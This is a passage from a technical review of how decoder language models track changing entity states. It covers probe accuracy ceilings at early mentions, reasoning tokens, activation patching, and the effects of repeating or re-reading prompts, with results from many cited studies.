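| Replace it with a stated value | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| Update it from its own old value | x = x + 5 |
| Exchange values between variables | x, y = y, x |

They prove that an idealized fixed-depth transformer can handle the first three at any length. It can also handle exchanges among three objects, and five is the smallest number for which exchanges become hard in this sense. The proof requires precision that grows with the length of the text, and transformers with less precision can do less. Still, when a model returns an old value after many plain reassignments, as in the tests of interference, the cause may not be a lack of depth.

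### Writing the state down

A model that writes out intermediate results can do a longer calculation than its layers allow in one pass. In the eight-swap example, it can write "The key is now in Box 2", then "The key is now in Box 3", and so on. Each sentence mentions the key again after a swap, so its vectors can hold the new location. To work out the next location, the model can use just the latest sentence and the next swap. The written tokens enter at the bottom of the network, so all the layers are available again for the next step.

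Writing out the steps makes the text longer, and each new token takes another pass through the network. Merrill and Sabharwal prove, again under a standard conjecture, that the number of written steps has to grow faster than the logarithm of the input length. Earlier work that Lee cites shows that a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough. Written sentences also go out of date. "The key is now in Box 3" stays in the text after the key has moved to Box 4, so the model has to select the right record at later positions. Reasoning models may also restate parts of the prompt, which creates later mentions even before they work anything out.

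### How much written reasoning helps general models

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that written reasoning improved accuracy on state tracking. Without it, small and older models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 got much worse when an answer depended on just two changes.

Lee measured a larger effect with permutations of five objects. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B gave the right result for 3 of 100 sequences of two permutations. Its usual error was to repeat the latest permutation as if it were the state. With reasoning, it got 96 right. It also solved every sequence of 8, 16 and 32 permutations, using about 230 to 250 tokens per permutation.

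A shortage of layers can't easily explain the failure at two permutations, since combining two takes a single round, and the much smaller Pythia-160M learned to combine 100 of them. More likely, Qwen had not learned to combine permutations within its layers, but could do so by writing out steps it had learned. Lee likewise warns that the theoretical limit doesn't identify the cause of errors on short inputs.

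Lee also gave ten models texts in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five texts by reasoning, while four other models solved none. Sonnet used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. It used about 30 tokens per swap at every length, as one would expect from a model that writes out each step.

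In a second condition, seven of the models only listed the swaps, 50 lines at a time, and an ordinary program applied them. All seven then solved every text, including the four that had solved none by reasoning. They could read each change correctly, so their difficulty was combining the changes over a long text. Using the program also cut Sonnet's median time from 136 seconds to 10.

Some failures on long texts come from limits on how much a model may write. Petty and colleagues found that four recent commercial models fell to chance on self-updates and exchanges when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. When Lee ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 30 of the self-update problems, it got all 17 that it finished right and reached the output limit on the other 13. But GPT-6 Sol got none of 30 exchange problems right and reached the limit on only four. With four times the limit and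 a higher reasoning setting, it solved one.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested what the written text contributes by having models manage files that may be locked. A background job occasionally switches a file's lock on or off and reports which file it switched, but not whether that file is now locked. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. When it reasoned before each action, the figure was 1.4 to 2.3 percent. Working out whether a file is locked mostly means tracking whether the job has switched its lock an odd or even number of times, which doesn't require a long chain of steps. Reasoning can therefore help even where theory doesn't require it.

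The content of the reasoning mattered, since a row of dots of the same length didn't produce the benefit. When Mouseli and Moayedi inserted reasoning written for a history with one different lock, the model followed it even though it contradicted the actual history. But an accurate table of all the locks didn't produce the full benefit, so storing the current state is only part of what reasoning does. The model may also need reasoning to decide on a safe action.

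Reasoning written before a state change was a poor substitute for reasoning after it. In 75 cases, a note correctly described a file as unlocked and the job then locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file 31 times when the note was in the prompt and 10 times when it wasn't. With both the note and new reasoning, it still moved the file 21 times. In all 21 cases, the job had also switched that file's lock earlier, so the model may have confused the two events. In a repeat of the test, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence cut these errors from 26 to 13.

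## What a probe on a single mention can show

To find out what a model represents about an entity, researchers often apply a probe to the vector at a mention of the entity's name. In a decoder, the vector at an early mention depends only on the text up to that point, so a probe there can predict the entity's final state only as well as that text allows. The early text is often enough for a good prediction, and the resulting high score is easy to mistake for evidence that the model has updated the entity's state.

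### The ceiling

Let X be the tokens up to and including the mention, R the model's vector there, and S the entity's final state. A probe g turns R into an answer. For any given opening, R is always the same, so the probe always gives the same answer. The chance that this answer is right can't be higher than the probability of the most likely final state after that opening. Averaging over all openings gives

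P(g(R) = S) ≤ E[maxₛ P(S = s | X)]

The right side is the score of an ideal guesser who has read the opening and knows how often each final state follows it. The bound holds for any probe, whether linear or a deep network, even one that reads every layer at every position up to the mention. More training data can bring the probe's score closer to the bound but not above it, except by luck on a small test set.

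A probe can also fall well short of the ceiling, because information can be present but hard to use. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the readable version.

### When half the entities move

Suppose there are seven boxes, and each text begins "The key is in Box n", with every n equally likely. In half the texts, a later sentence moves the key to one of the other six boxes, chosen at random. If a text begins "The key is in Box 1", the key ends up in Box 1 with probability 1/2 and in each other box with probability 1/12. The best guess from the first sentence is Box 1, so a probe on that sentence can predict the final box with at most 50 percent accuracy.

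A random guess at the box would be right 14 percent of the time. A probe for the box number could score three and a half times that with no information about any move, by correctly locating all the keys that stayed and only those.

At the word "key", the text hasn't yet given the first location, so the ceiling on a probe's score is only 14 percent. If the texts began "Box 1 contains the key" instead, the ceiling at "key" would be 50 percent. Changing the word order can therefore more than triple a probe's score, even if the model tracks the key equally well in both versions.

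Predictable changes raise the ceiling further. Suppose half the texts are about a key and half about a coin. Keys move in 90 percent of their texts and coins in 10 percent. An object that moves always goes to the next box in order, with Box 1 following Box 7. Half of all the objects still move, but the best guess is now Box 2 after "The key is in Box 1" and Box 1 after "The coin is in Box 1", and each guess is right 90 percent of the time.

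| Moves | Probe position | Ceiling | Assuming no change | Best guess, moved objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Before the first location | 14% | not possible | 14% |
| Random | At the first location | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Predictable | At the first location | 90% | 50% | 90% |

In the last row, a probe could beat the no-change rule by 40 points and do well on the objects that moved by using only where keys and coins are usually found, so neither result would be enough to show updating. Ordinary text has many such patterns. For example, Kim and Schuster mention that eggs often end up in a bowl.

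When the opening of a text gives no hint of what will change, the ceiling on a probe's accuracy at the first location is the larger of 1 − c and cq, where c is the share of entities that change and q is the share of those changes that lead to the most common new state.

### An encoder that did update early mentions

The best-known experiment with probes on early mentions comes from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). It probed the bidirectional encoders of BART and T5, which are both encoder-decoder models.

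One of their two datasets, Alchemy, was the beaker test that Kim and Schuster later criticized. Each text describes the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Li and colleagues trained the models to predict the next instruction, froze them, and trained a linear probe to identify what each beaker contained after the instructions so far. The probe read only the beaker's initial description. For the first beaker, it averaged the vectors for a phrase such as "the first beaker has 2 green" and chose the best match among the model's vectors for all possible descriptions.

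| Method | Beakers correct |
|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% |
| Probe on an untrained model | 64.9% |
| Assume no change | 62.7% |
| Always give the most common final state | 32.4% |

With the formula above, c is 0.373, and 24.9 percent of all beakers started with liquid and ended up empty. If the descriptions gave no hint of the instructions, a probe limited to the description could score about 62.7 percent. The probes scored 12 to 13 points more.

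BART's extra points probably came from information about the instructions that reached the earlier words through the encoder. The probe was wrong about 13.3 percent of the beakers that stayed the same and 44.6 percent of those that changed, so it was right about more than half of the changed ones. Without the instructions, it could have done this only if the descriptions predicted which beakers people would use. The information also reached the description of the right beaker, since probes on other beakers' descriptions barely beat the 32.4 percent baseline.

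Most of this information seems to have been crude. Kim and Schuster separated out the easy cases, the 87.6 percent in which the beaker either had its initial contents or was empty. The probe got 86.8 percent of these right, but only 3.1 percent of the rest. So the early mention often reflected that someone had emptied the beaker, but a linear probe could hardly ever read the result of pouring or mixing there.

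### First and last mentions

The other dataset, TextWorld, consists of transcripts of text games in which a player explores rooms, opens chests and picks up keys. The transcripts mention the same things repeatedly, so Li and colleagues could compare probes on the first and last mention of each. They measured the share of entities, or pairs of entities, for which the probe got every fact right, and the share of game states it got completely right.

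| | First mention | Last mention |
|---|---|---|
| BART, entities | 93.6% | 96.5% |
| T5, entities | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| BART, whole states | 49.6% | 55.1% |
| T5, whole states | 51.5% | 58.6% |

Probing the last mention worked better, but on entities the first was only two to three points behind. Both mentions can draw on the whole transcript in an encoder, but in a decoder the first couldn't reflect anything the player did later. A probe there might still score well because many facts hardly vary. For example, the chest of drawers is in the bedroom in every game. Kim and Schuster found that giving the most common answer from the training data, without reading the transcript, was right 88.5 percent of the time.

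The high scores are also weak evidence about where the encoder stores the information. When Li and colleagues probed mentions of one entity for facts about another, accuracy fell by only one to three points.

### Swapping encodings of the same words

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models used these early representations. They wrote two texts with the same initial description. At the end of the first text, the first beaker is emptied, and at the end of the second, the second beaker is. In the encoder's output for the first text, they replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. If the vectors for a beaker's description hold its current state, the decoder should now treat both beakers as empty and write instructions that use neither.

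| Vectors given to the decoder | BART, consistent with both empty | T5, consistent with both empty |
|---|---|---|
| First text | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| Second text | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Mixed | 57.7% | 75.4% |

The vectors for the same words differed between the two texts, and the difference affected what the models wrote. Kim and Schuster point out that the instruction was always to drain a beaker completely. The swap therefore shows that draining affected the earlier vectors, but it doesn't show that they would hold the result of a more complicated change.

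Neither result could occur in a decoder. The two texts are identical until the final instruction, so a decoder's vectors for the second beaker's description would be identical too. Replacing one set with the other would change nothing, and the mixed row would be the same as the first. The probe would also give the same answer for a beaker whatever the instructions were, so it could beat the no-change rule only if the description predicted the instructions.

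Later summaries can obscure this limit. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes the finding as being about "Transformer LM representations" of entity mentions, without separating encoders from decoders. For a decoder, the description can hold only at positions after the change. Andreas also writes that the models never poured from a beaker that the researchers had edited to be empty, but in the original results, 35 percent of BART's instructions and 16 percent of T5's were inconsistent with the second beaker being empty.

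### Reading one entity at another's mention

In a decoder, later tokens can hold information about a change to an entity even if they don't mention that entity. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) looked for information about earlier entities in Qwen3-32B, a decoder. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, with four sentences per character. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as "brave" or "patient". They applied a probe to the vectors at the full stops in layer 45 of 64 to try to identify the trait of every character introduced so far.

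An ordinary linear probe has one set of weights for each trait, which assumes that the model represents "brave" the same way wherever it appears. Bogdan and Lindsey allowed several sets, which they call slots, and trained the probe to choose among them for each character and position. The probe identified 29.7 percent of traits with one slot, 47.0 percent with two, and 56.3 percent with four, compared with 7 percent by chance.

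One slot of the probe learned to read the character the text was currently describing, and another learned to read the previous character. The probe was nearly perfect for the current character and still good for the previous one, but its accuracy dropped for earlier characters, except the first. The weights of the two slots were almost uncorrelated (0.11). A probe trained only on current characters would therefore probably miss the previous character's trait, even though the vector contains it.

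Bogdan and Lindsey then tested what the model used this information for, with short lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool." In one test, they asked the model who came after Alice. They made a second list in which Alice and a later character had swapped places, and copied the vectors for the characters that followed these two from the second list into the first. "Bob is cool" has the same words in both lists, so its vectors could differ only in what they held about the earlier text. The model's answer shifted towards the correct answer for the second list. The prior-entity slot also helped the model detect whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits.

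A probe could read from Bob's sentence that the previous character was tall, but for simpler questions the model used Alice's sentence instead. When the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, changing the vectors in Alice's sentence changed the answer, but changing those in Bob's had almost no effect. The same was true when the model had to name the tall character.

The experiments show that a position can hold information about an entity that the model uses for some questions and not for others. The traits never change in these prompts, so the experiments don't show how models handle updates. But even if a probe finds a box's new contents in the next sentence, the model may not use them when answering a question about that box.

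Other models may make more use of such information. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where the model has to link "food" to each person in a different way. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on questions about these sentences, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly answered correctly. Most models scored almost perfectly when each fact had its own sentence.

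### When the probe does the tracking

A probe placed after the change avoids the limit set by the early opening, but a powerful probe may then work out the state itself. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) demonstrated this with stories in which people walk between rooms and pick up or drop objects. If Mary picks up a football and walks to the garden, the football is in the garden too, though the sentence about the walk doesn't mention it. Even the last mention of the football therefore comes before its location last changes.

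Liu took Qwen2.5-7B's vector at the end of each sentence. A linear probe that read one vector at a time identified 42.0 percent of object locations. A second system read the vectors in order, tracked where each person was and who held each object, and applied a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is. This system identified 98.1 percent of the locations.

Liu then repeated the test with the input embeddings of each sentence in place of the model's vectors. These embeddings contain only the words of that sentence, yet the system scored 98.5 percent. It could therefore do the tracking from a report of each event, without the language model. Scoring the steps where people had just moved separately wouldn't have exposed this, because with the model's vectors the system located people correctly in 99.6 percent of those steps and 98.5 percent of the others.

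### What success and failure imply

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that even a simple probe on a well-chosen position may rely on something that merely correlates with the property. The model also may not use what the probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this for a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27 percent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent.

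A probe's failure is just as easy to misread. If a probe can't find the key's new location at the first "key", that is expected, because the causal mask keeps that token from receiving information that comes later in the text. Later tokens may still use the mention to look up information about the key.

A wrong answer also doesn't show that the value is missing, as Guo and colleagues' probes illustrated. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a final-layer probe likewise recovered the correct value for 73.9 percent of wrong answers, compared with about 2 percent by chance.

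Ravulapalli and Chadha explain why answers alone can't settle the matter. Suppose a model retains a value with probability s, finds a retained value with probability a, and otherwise guesses with a chance b of being right. Its accuracy is then

b + (1 − b)sa

With b = 0.04, an accuracy of 52 percent requires sa = 0.5. The model's answers would look the same whether it retained half the values and found all of those, or retained all of them and found half.

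### Designing a test for a decoder

A test can avoid most of these problems if we slightly reword the running example so that the move doesn't name the objects, as in one of Kim and Schuster's variants of the box task.

| Description | Move | Box 3 then holds | The key is then in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in Box 1, coin in Box 2 | Contents of Box 1 to Box 3 | key | Box 3 |
| Key in Box 1, coin in Box 2 | Contents of Box 2 to Box 3 | coin | Box 1 |
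| Coin in Box 1, key in Box 2 | Contents of Box 1 to Box 3 | coin | Box 2 |
| Coin in Box 1, key in Box 2 | Contents of Box 2 to Box 3 | key | Box 3 |

The top two texts share their description, and so do the bottom two. A probe on the description must give the same answer for both texts in a pair, so it can locate the key correctly in at most one of them. This limits its accuracy to 50 percent, and we don't need to estimate how predictable the texts are to know that. A higher score would mean that the test is flawed, for example because the tokenizer splits the openings differently, or that the model isn't a strict decoder. Texts with the same description should all go in the same set, training or test, so that the probe can't benefit from having seen one member of a pair.

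The "3" at the end of the move is the first position where the model could have worked out what Box 3 now holds. The answer depends on both the description and the move. If the vector there were only the sum of a separate signal for each, a linear probe could get at most three of the four texts right. A score well above 75 percent over many such texts would be evidence that the model had combined the description and the move. Researchers should also try the same probe on the input embeddings and on an untrained model, since a large network can mix signals in useful ways by accident.

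Less tightly controlled texts require at least a comparison with the no-change rule. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reports results by the number of operations that affected the box in question. *Conditional probing* offers a more general method, which measures how much a representation adds to a baseline. Here the baseline would be the initial state and anything else in the opening that helps predict a change.

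Besides avoiding words such as "drain", Kim and Schuster say that the states should not follow patterns common in ordinary text and that training and test texts should share few words. To stop a model from filling in a memorized template, they also made sure that no initial description in the test set was a copy of a training description with only the object names changed.

If the probe succeeds at the "3", activation patching can test whether the model uses the information the probe found. A researcher would run the model on the first text and replace the vectors at that position with those from the third text, which has the same move but a different description. If the model relies on a record there, its answer for Box 3 should change from "key" to "coin". Its answer for Box 2, which is "coin" in the first text, should stay the same. Ravulapalli and Chadha recommend checking other entities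 in this way, because a patch that disturbs every answer doesn't isolate the record of one box.

If the answer for Box 3 stays the same, the next positions to test are those in the question, especially the final "the", where Tang and colleagues could best read the box's contents.

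## Why repeating or re-reading a prompt can help

The vector at an early mention of an entity can't include information about a later change, but a user can mention the entity again after the change. If the user pastes the whole prompt in twice, every word in the second copy comes after the complete first copy. The model can then compute new vectors for the early words with the later text available, without changing the mask. Many models answer better when they get a prompt this way, but it is much less clear how much of the improvement comes from recomputing the state of entities that changed.

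### What the second copy can use

Suppose a prompt of n tokens appears twice in a row. The second copy of token i is at position n + i and can attend to positions 1 to n + i, which include the whole first copy. The first copy of token i can still attend only to positions 1 to i, so its vector is the same as if the prompt had appeared once.

The running example has 25 tokens, so its second copy takes up positions 26 to 50.

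| Word | First copy | Can use the full move | Second copy | Can use the full move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "key", first sentence | 2 | no | 27 | yes |
| "1", first sentence | 6 | no | 31 | yes |
| "coin", second sentence | 9 | no | 34 | yes |
| "key", third sentence | 17 | no | 42 | yes |
| final "the" | 25 | yes | 50 | yes |

In the first copy of the prompt, the description of the move ends at position 20. If the model has linked the key with Box 2 at that position by layer 10, position 27 can use the result from layer 11 upwards.

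In the last row, position 25 can already attend to the whole prompt, and position 50 has access to no additional facts. Any gain must therefore come from the vectors at the positions between them.

Extra copies alone would do nothing. Suppose the second copy's keys and values were exact duplicates of the first copy's. With a score sⱼ and a value vⱼ for each token, every term in the attention sum would appear twice:

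Σ 2e^(sⱼ)vⱼ / Σ 2e^(sⱼ) = Σ e^(sⱼ)vⱼ / Σ e^(sⱼ)

The twos cancel, so the output is the same as with one copy. (Text outside the repeated part, such as general instructions before the prompt, would lose some weight.) Repetition can make a difference only because the second copy's vectors differ from the first's. They have different positions and can contain information from more text.

A second copy of the prompt doesn't add layers. It can use a result from layer 10 of the first copy only in layer 11 or above, so the longest chain of dependent steps is no longer than before. Written reasoning can lengthen this chain because each new token carries a result back to the bottom layer.

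Repetition also has a drawback for texts that describe changes. After the first copy has described the key's move, position 31 repeats that the key is in Box 1, and a reader might think it has returned there. In the running example, the second copy then describes the move again, so the answer is unaffected. But repeating only the instruction "Swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2" would undo the first swap.

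### Re-reading a question

In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Xu, Tao and colleagues repeated questions, with the words "Read the question again:" before the second copy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 19.5 to 24.8 percent without written reasoning, and from 59.0 to 61.6 percent with it. In an attention map from LLaMA-2, words in the second copy attended to words that come later in the first.

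Re-reading improved ChatGPT's results in 71 percent of the experiments but sometimes made them worse. When ChatGPT was not told to reason step by step, re-reading lowered its accuracy on algebra problems from the AQuA set from 63.8 to 59.5 percent. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at two or three readings and then declined. Xu and colleagues suggest that with many copies of the question, the model starts to repeat it instead of answering it.

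Introducing the second copy with "Read the question again:" seems to have contributed to the gain. Without the instruction to reason, ChatGPT scored 77.8 percent on GSM8K with one copy of the question, 78.1 percent with two copies, and 79.5 percent with those words between the copies. The difference between the first two scores is too small to mean much on a test of 1,319 problems.

### Do early words really take in later text?

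Springer, Kotha and colleagues tested this directly in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024). They wanted to represent a whole text as a single vector, as search systems do to compare texts. The usual method is to average a model's vectors over all the words, but in a decoder this can make two texts look too similar. "She loves summer" may continue with "but dislikes the heat" or "for the warm evenings", and the vectors for the first three words are identical in both cases.

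"Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings" proposes echo embeddings, which give the model the text twice and average the vectors from only the second copy. To test whether the vectors for early words in that copy carry information about later words, the paper uses sets of three texts that begin with the same words. Two have endings with the same meaning, and the third ends differently. Mistral-7B processed each text twice in a row, and only the vectors for the shared beginning in the second copy were averaged. These averages were typically more similar for texts with matching endings than for texts with different endings. Since the averaged words were the same in all three texts, the difference had to come from the endings.

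On a standard set of embedding tests, echo embeddings scored nearly 10 points higher than ordinary ones from the same model. When the model was trained to produce embeddings, the advantage shrank to about 0.7 points. The experiment shows that the second copy of an early word can hold information about later text, but that information concerned general meaning. The word's vector could reflect a later mention of heat without containing the result of any change to the entity.

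### Reading a document with the question in view

*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason for repeating prompts to recurrent models such as Mamba, which compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. If a long article about Galileo comes before the question, the model has to select which facts to keep before it has read the question. Repeating the prompt puts the question before the second copy of the article, so the model may need to keep only one fact from it.

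One study gave recurrent models the document and question twice, in the order document, question, document, question. During the second reading, the model can select facts with the question already in its memory. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points on average over 16 models and six tasks. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), a later paper on related models, describes putting the repetition in the training data instead, by copying passages of about 64 tokens to later places in ordinary text. The prompt stays the same.

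Limited memory can't be the whole explanation. Arora and colleagues included a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters for comparison, and it also improved, from 47.8 to 57.8 percent, even though a transformer's key-value cache retains every token.

*Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) found that repeating only the question had no clear effect. The study gave five models 500 questions from each of three reading tests and repeated each question one, three or five times. Putting the question both before and after the passage, so that the model had already seen the question when it read the passage, did no better than putting it only after. On HotPotQA, where answers require facts from several places, GPT-4o-mini scored 56 percent with the question on both sides and 58 percent with it only at the end. DeepSeek-V3 scored 63 percent either way.

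With 500 questions, a score near 58 percent has a standard error of about two points, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. On SQuAD, the larger models already scored 96 to 99 percent, so they had almost no room to improve. But a gain as large as the one Arora and colleagues found should have been visible on HotPotQA.

### Seventy tests of repeated prompts

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the entire prompt, with nothing between the copies. They tested seven commercial models in February and March 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek V3.

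The experiments used five public benchmarks and two custom tests. ARC, OpenBookQA and MMLU-Pro have multiple-choice questions, while GSM8K and MATH have maths problems. In NameIndex, the model reads 50 names and has to give the 25th. In MiddleMatch, it reads a list of 40 names or numbers with many repeats and has to find the one between two given items. Each multiple-choice benchmark had two versions, one with the question before the answer options and one with it after. This made ten set-ups per model, or 70 across the seven models.

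When the models were not asked to reason, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of the 70 tests and significantly worsened them in none. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, only three or four tests would be expected to show a significant improvement, and about as many a significant decline.

The gains varied widely. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21.33 to 97.33 percent on NameIndex. On multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it. With the options first, the model processes each option before it reaches the question, and the second copy removes this disadvantage.

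Leviathan and colleagues tested whether the longer input alone explained the improvement by adding full stops to the prompt until it was as long as two copies. This didn't improve accuracy. Three copies often did much better than two on NameIndex and MiddleMatch, but they did about the same on most other tests.

Repeating a short prompt adds little time, since the model processes the input in parallel and doesn't write a longer answer. Response times rose only for the Claude models on very long requests.

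When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt made little difference, with five wins, one loss and 22 ties in 28 tests. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this because reasoning often starts by restating the prompt.

The most impressive result is on NameIndex, but it has no bearing on changed states, because the 25th name stays the 25th name throughout. On the first reading, nothing prompts the model to count the names, because the question comes after the list. On the second, the question is already in the context, so the model can count the names or mark the right one when it reaches it. Putting the question before the list in a single copy of the prompt would test this explanation, but Leviathan and colleagues tried both orders only on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

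### Answer options that come too early

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested how prompt order affects 21 decoders with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four reading tests. Average accuracy was 69.26 percent when the passage came before the question and options. When the passage came after them, accuracy was 54.54 percent, almost the same as with no passage.

Two possible explanations for the lower accuracy don't involve the mask. The models might be unused to seeing the options before the passage, but then worked examples should help, and five of them raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models might also forget the options while reading the passage, but they repeated 94.7 percent of them correctly, slightly more than when the options came after the passage.

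That leaves the causal mask as the main suspect. An option that comes before the passage has the same vector whatever the passage contains. The final position can attend to both, but it has to compare all the options with the passage by itself. Three experiments changed what the options could draw on:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.26% |
| Passage first, options blocked from attending to it | 42.46% |
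| Options first | 54.54% |
| Options first, with vectors from the passage-first run | 60.49% |
| Options first, then repeated after the passage | 62.76% |

Repeating the options recovered 56 percent of the gap between the two orders. Replacing the options' vectors recovered 40 percent without adding any tokens, so a longer prompt or extra copies of the options can't explain that 40 percent.

The blocking experiment is harder to interpret because it should have recreated the options-first condition, but its accuracy was 12 points lower. The unfamiliar attention pattern probably caused some of that gap.

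Other kinds of model mostly fit the explanation. Flan-T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, had a gap of 2.30 points between the two orders. Dream, a language model with two-way attention, had almost none. BERT and its relatives had a gap of 0.02 points, but this may mean little, because a model that can't do the task would score about the same in either order. Ok and Lee liken the BERT models' pattern to that of small Mamba models that were close to guessing.

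The mask doesn't fully explain the gap, which was 22.4 points when the right answer was option A but 9.9 when it was option D. All four options come before the passage, so the mask cuts them off from it equally. Ok and Lee point out that D is closest to the passage.

For entity tracking, the experiment is the closest causal evidence that accuracy falls because early vectors lack later information. An option is like an early mention of an entity in that its status depends on later text. But the option doesn't change, and the passage doesn't make an earlier statement about it outdated.

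### Keeping only one copy, or repeating only a part

A second copy doubles the size of the key-value cache and roughly quadruples the work of attention on the prompt. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, therefore looked for cheaper versions. Their results for Qwen2.5-3B include MMLU, a test with exam questions from many subjects:

| Prompt | Average of seven benchmarks | MMLU | GSM8K |
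|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 66.9% | 62.5% | 84.2% |
| Two copies | 68.5% | 60.3% | 87.3% |
| Two copies, first one then deleted from the cache | 64.4% | 60.3% | 76.6% |
| One copy plus its most surprising tokens | 68.3% | 63.2% | 85.5% |

Adding a full second copy of the prompt raised accuracy by 1.6 points on average, far less than the largest gains for commercial models, and lowered accuracy on MMLU by 2.2 points. Of two other models tested on MMLU, Llama 3.2-3B gained 0.7 points and Gemma 4-E4B lost 1.1.

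Deleting the first copy, which Leviathan and colleagues had suggested trying as a way to save memory, lowered accuracy below that of an ordinary prompt. This suggests that the second copy's vectors don't hold everything useful, even though the second copy contains every word and its vectors can draw on more text than those of the first.

This suggests that the model still needs the first copy when it answers, but there may be a simpler explanation. Deleting the first half of the input can also delete its first token, on which models depend heavily. When Gong and colleagues cut off access to that token in a related experiment, LLaMA-65B's accuracy fell from 65.0 to 32.2 percent, below the 43.1 percent from guessing. A repeat of the deletion test should keep that token.

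The method in the last row appends only about 15 percent of the tokens, those the model found hard to predict from the preceding text. A small network predicts which tokens these are, which avoids an extra full pass. Repeating random or easily predicted tokens helped much less. In a story with state changes, though, the method might repeat "key" and "Box 1" but leave out the move.

### Reasoning models repeat prompts themselves

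Models that reason before answering often restate the problem without being told to. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found restatements at the start of 71 to 86 percent of the answers that three open reasoning models wrote to GSM8K problems. One of these models, a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, was right 63.8 percent of the time when it restated the problem and 57.2 percent of the time when it didn't. The two groups of problems may have differed in difficulty.

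To test for a causal effect, Hao and colleagues cut incorrect answers off halfway. They then had the model continue either directly or after the inserted words "now I need to look back at the question again:".

| Model | Direct continuation | With the inserted words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, not trained to reason | 10.6% | 10.6% |

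The inserted words helped the two reasoning models but not the base model. They contain none of the question's content, so they work as a prompt to go back and check. The comparison did not include a neutral phrase such as "now I need to continue", so it doesn't show whether any interruption would help a model abandon a wrong line of reasoning.

A restatement in the model's own words can help more than a pasted copy because the model can leave out irrelevant details and replace the old state with the current one. This may be one reason a pasted copy adds so little once a model reasons.

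Too much copying is a bad sign, however. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models maths problems hidden in long texts. As the texts grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of three-token sequences in a model's reasoning that also appeared in the prompt rose from 41.5 to 70.8 percent for Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0 to 29.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

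With the longest texts, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly 55 to 64 percent of the time when less than 40 percent of the ten-token sequences in its reasoning came from the prompt. As that share rose above 40 percent, accuracy dropped to 11 percent and then to zero, while the reasoning grew from about 21,000 to over 58,000 tokens. Harder problems might cause both more copying and more errors, but the pattern remained among problems that required the same number of steps.

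When the models answered correctly, more of the text they copied came from the facts needed for the solution and less from the filler. Fang and colleagues then trained models with a reward for copying relevant passages and a penalty for copying the rest. This raised average scores by up to 4.6 points compared with training that rewarded only correct answers.

### When more copies do harm

*When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) tested 13 models on a single noun repeated up to 30 times, followed by a new sentence with a gap that the noun could fill. In all 13 models, extra copies eventually made the typical noun less likely in the gap. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability peaked at 0.223 with three copies and fell to 0.065 with 30. When the gap came directly after the repeated words, more copies raised the probability until it levelled off.

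Two copies of a prompt are far fewer than 30, and most of the models performed best with three or more. The result is mainly a reason not to assume that ten copies will help more than two.

Gong and colleagues found a different problem with repeated worked examples. Their classification task used arbitrary labels, so the models had to learn each label's meaning from the examples. A model reading the second copy of an example can look up its label in the first copy instead of working out the rule. With LLaMA-65B and four examples, plain repetition raised average accuracy only from 59.83 to 60.18 percent. With many examples, repetition became harmful. On a film-review sentiment test, accuracy fell by about 12 points between 24 and 30 examples, and by another 25 between 30 and 40.

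They solved this by restricting attention so that each example in the second copy could use the other examples but not its own duplicate. Accuracy with four examples then rose to 64.96 percent.

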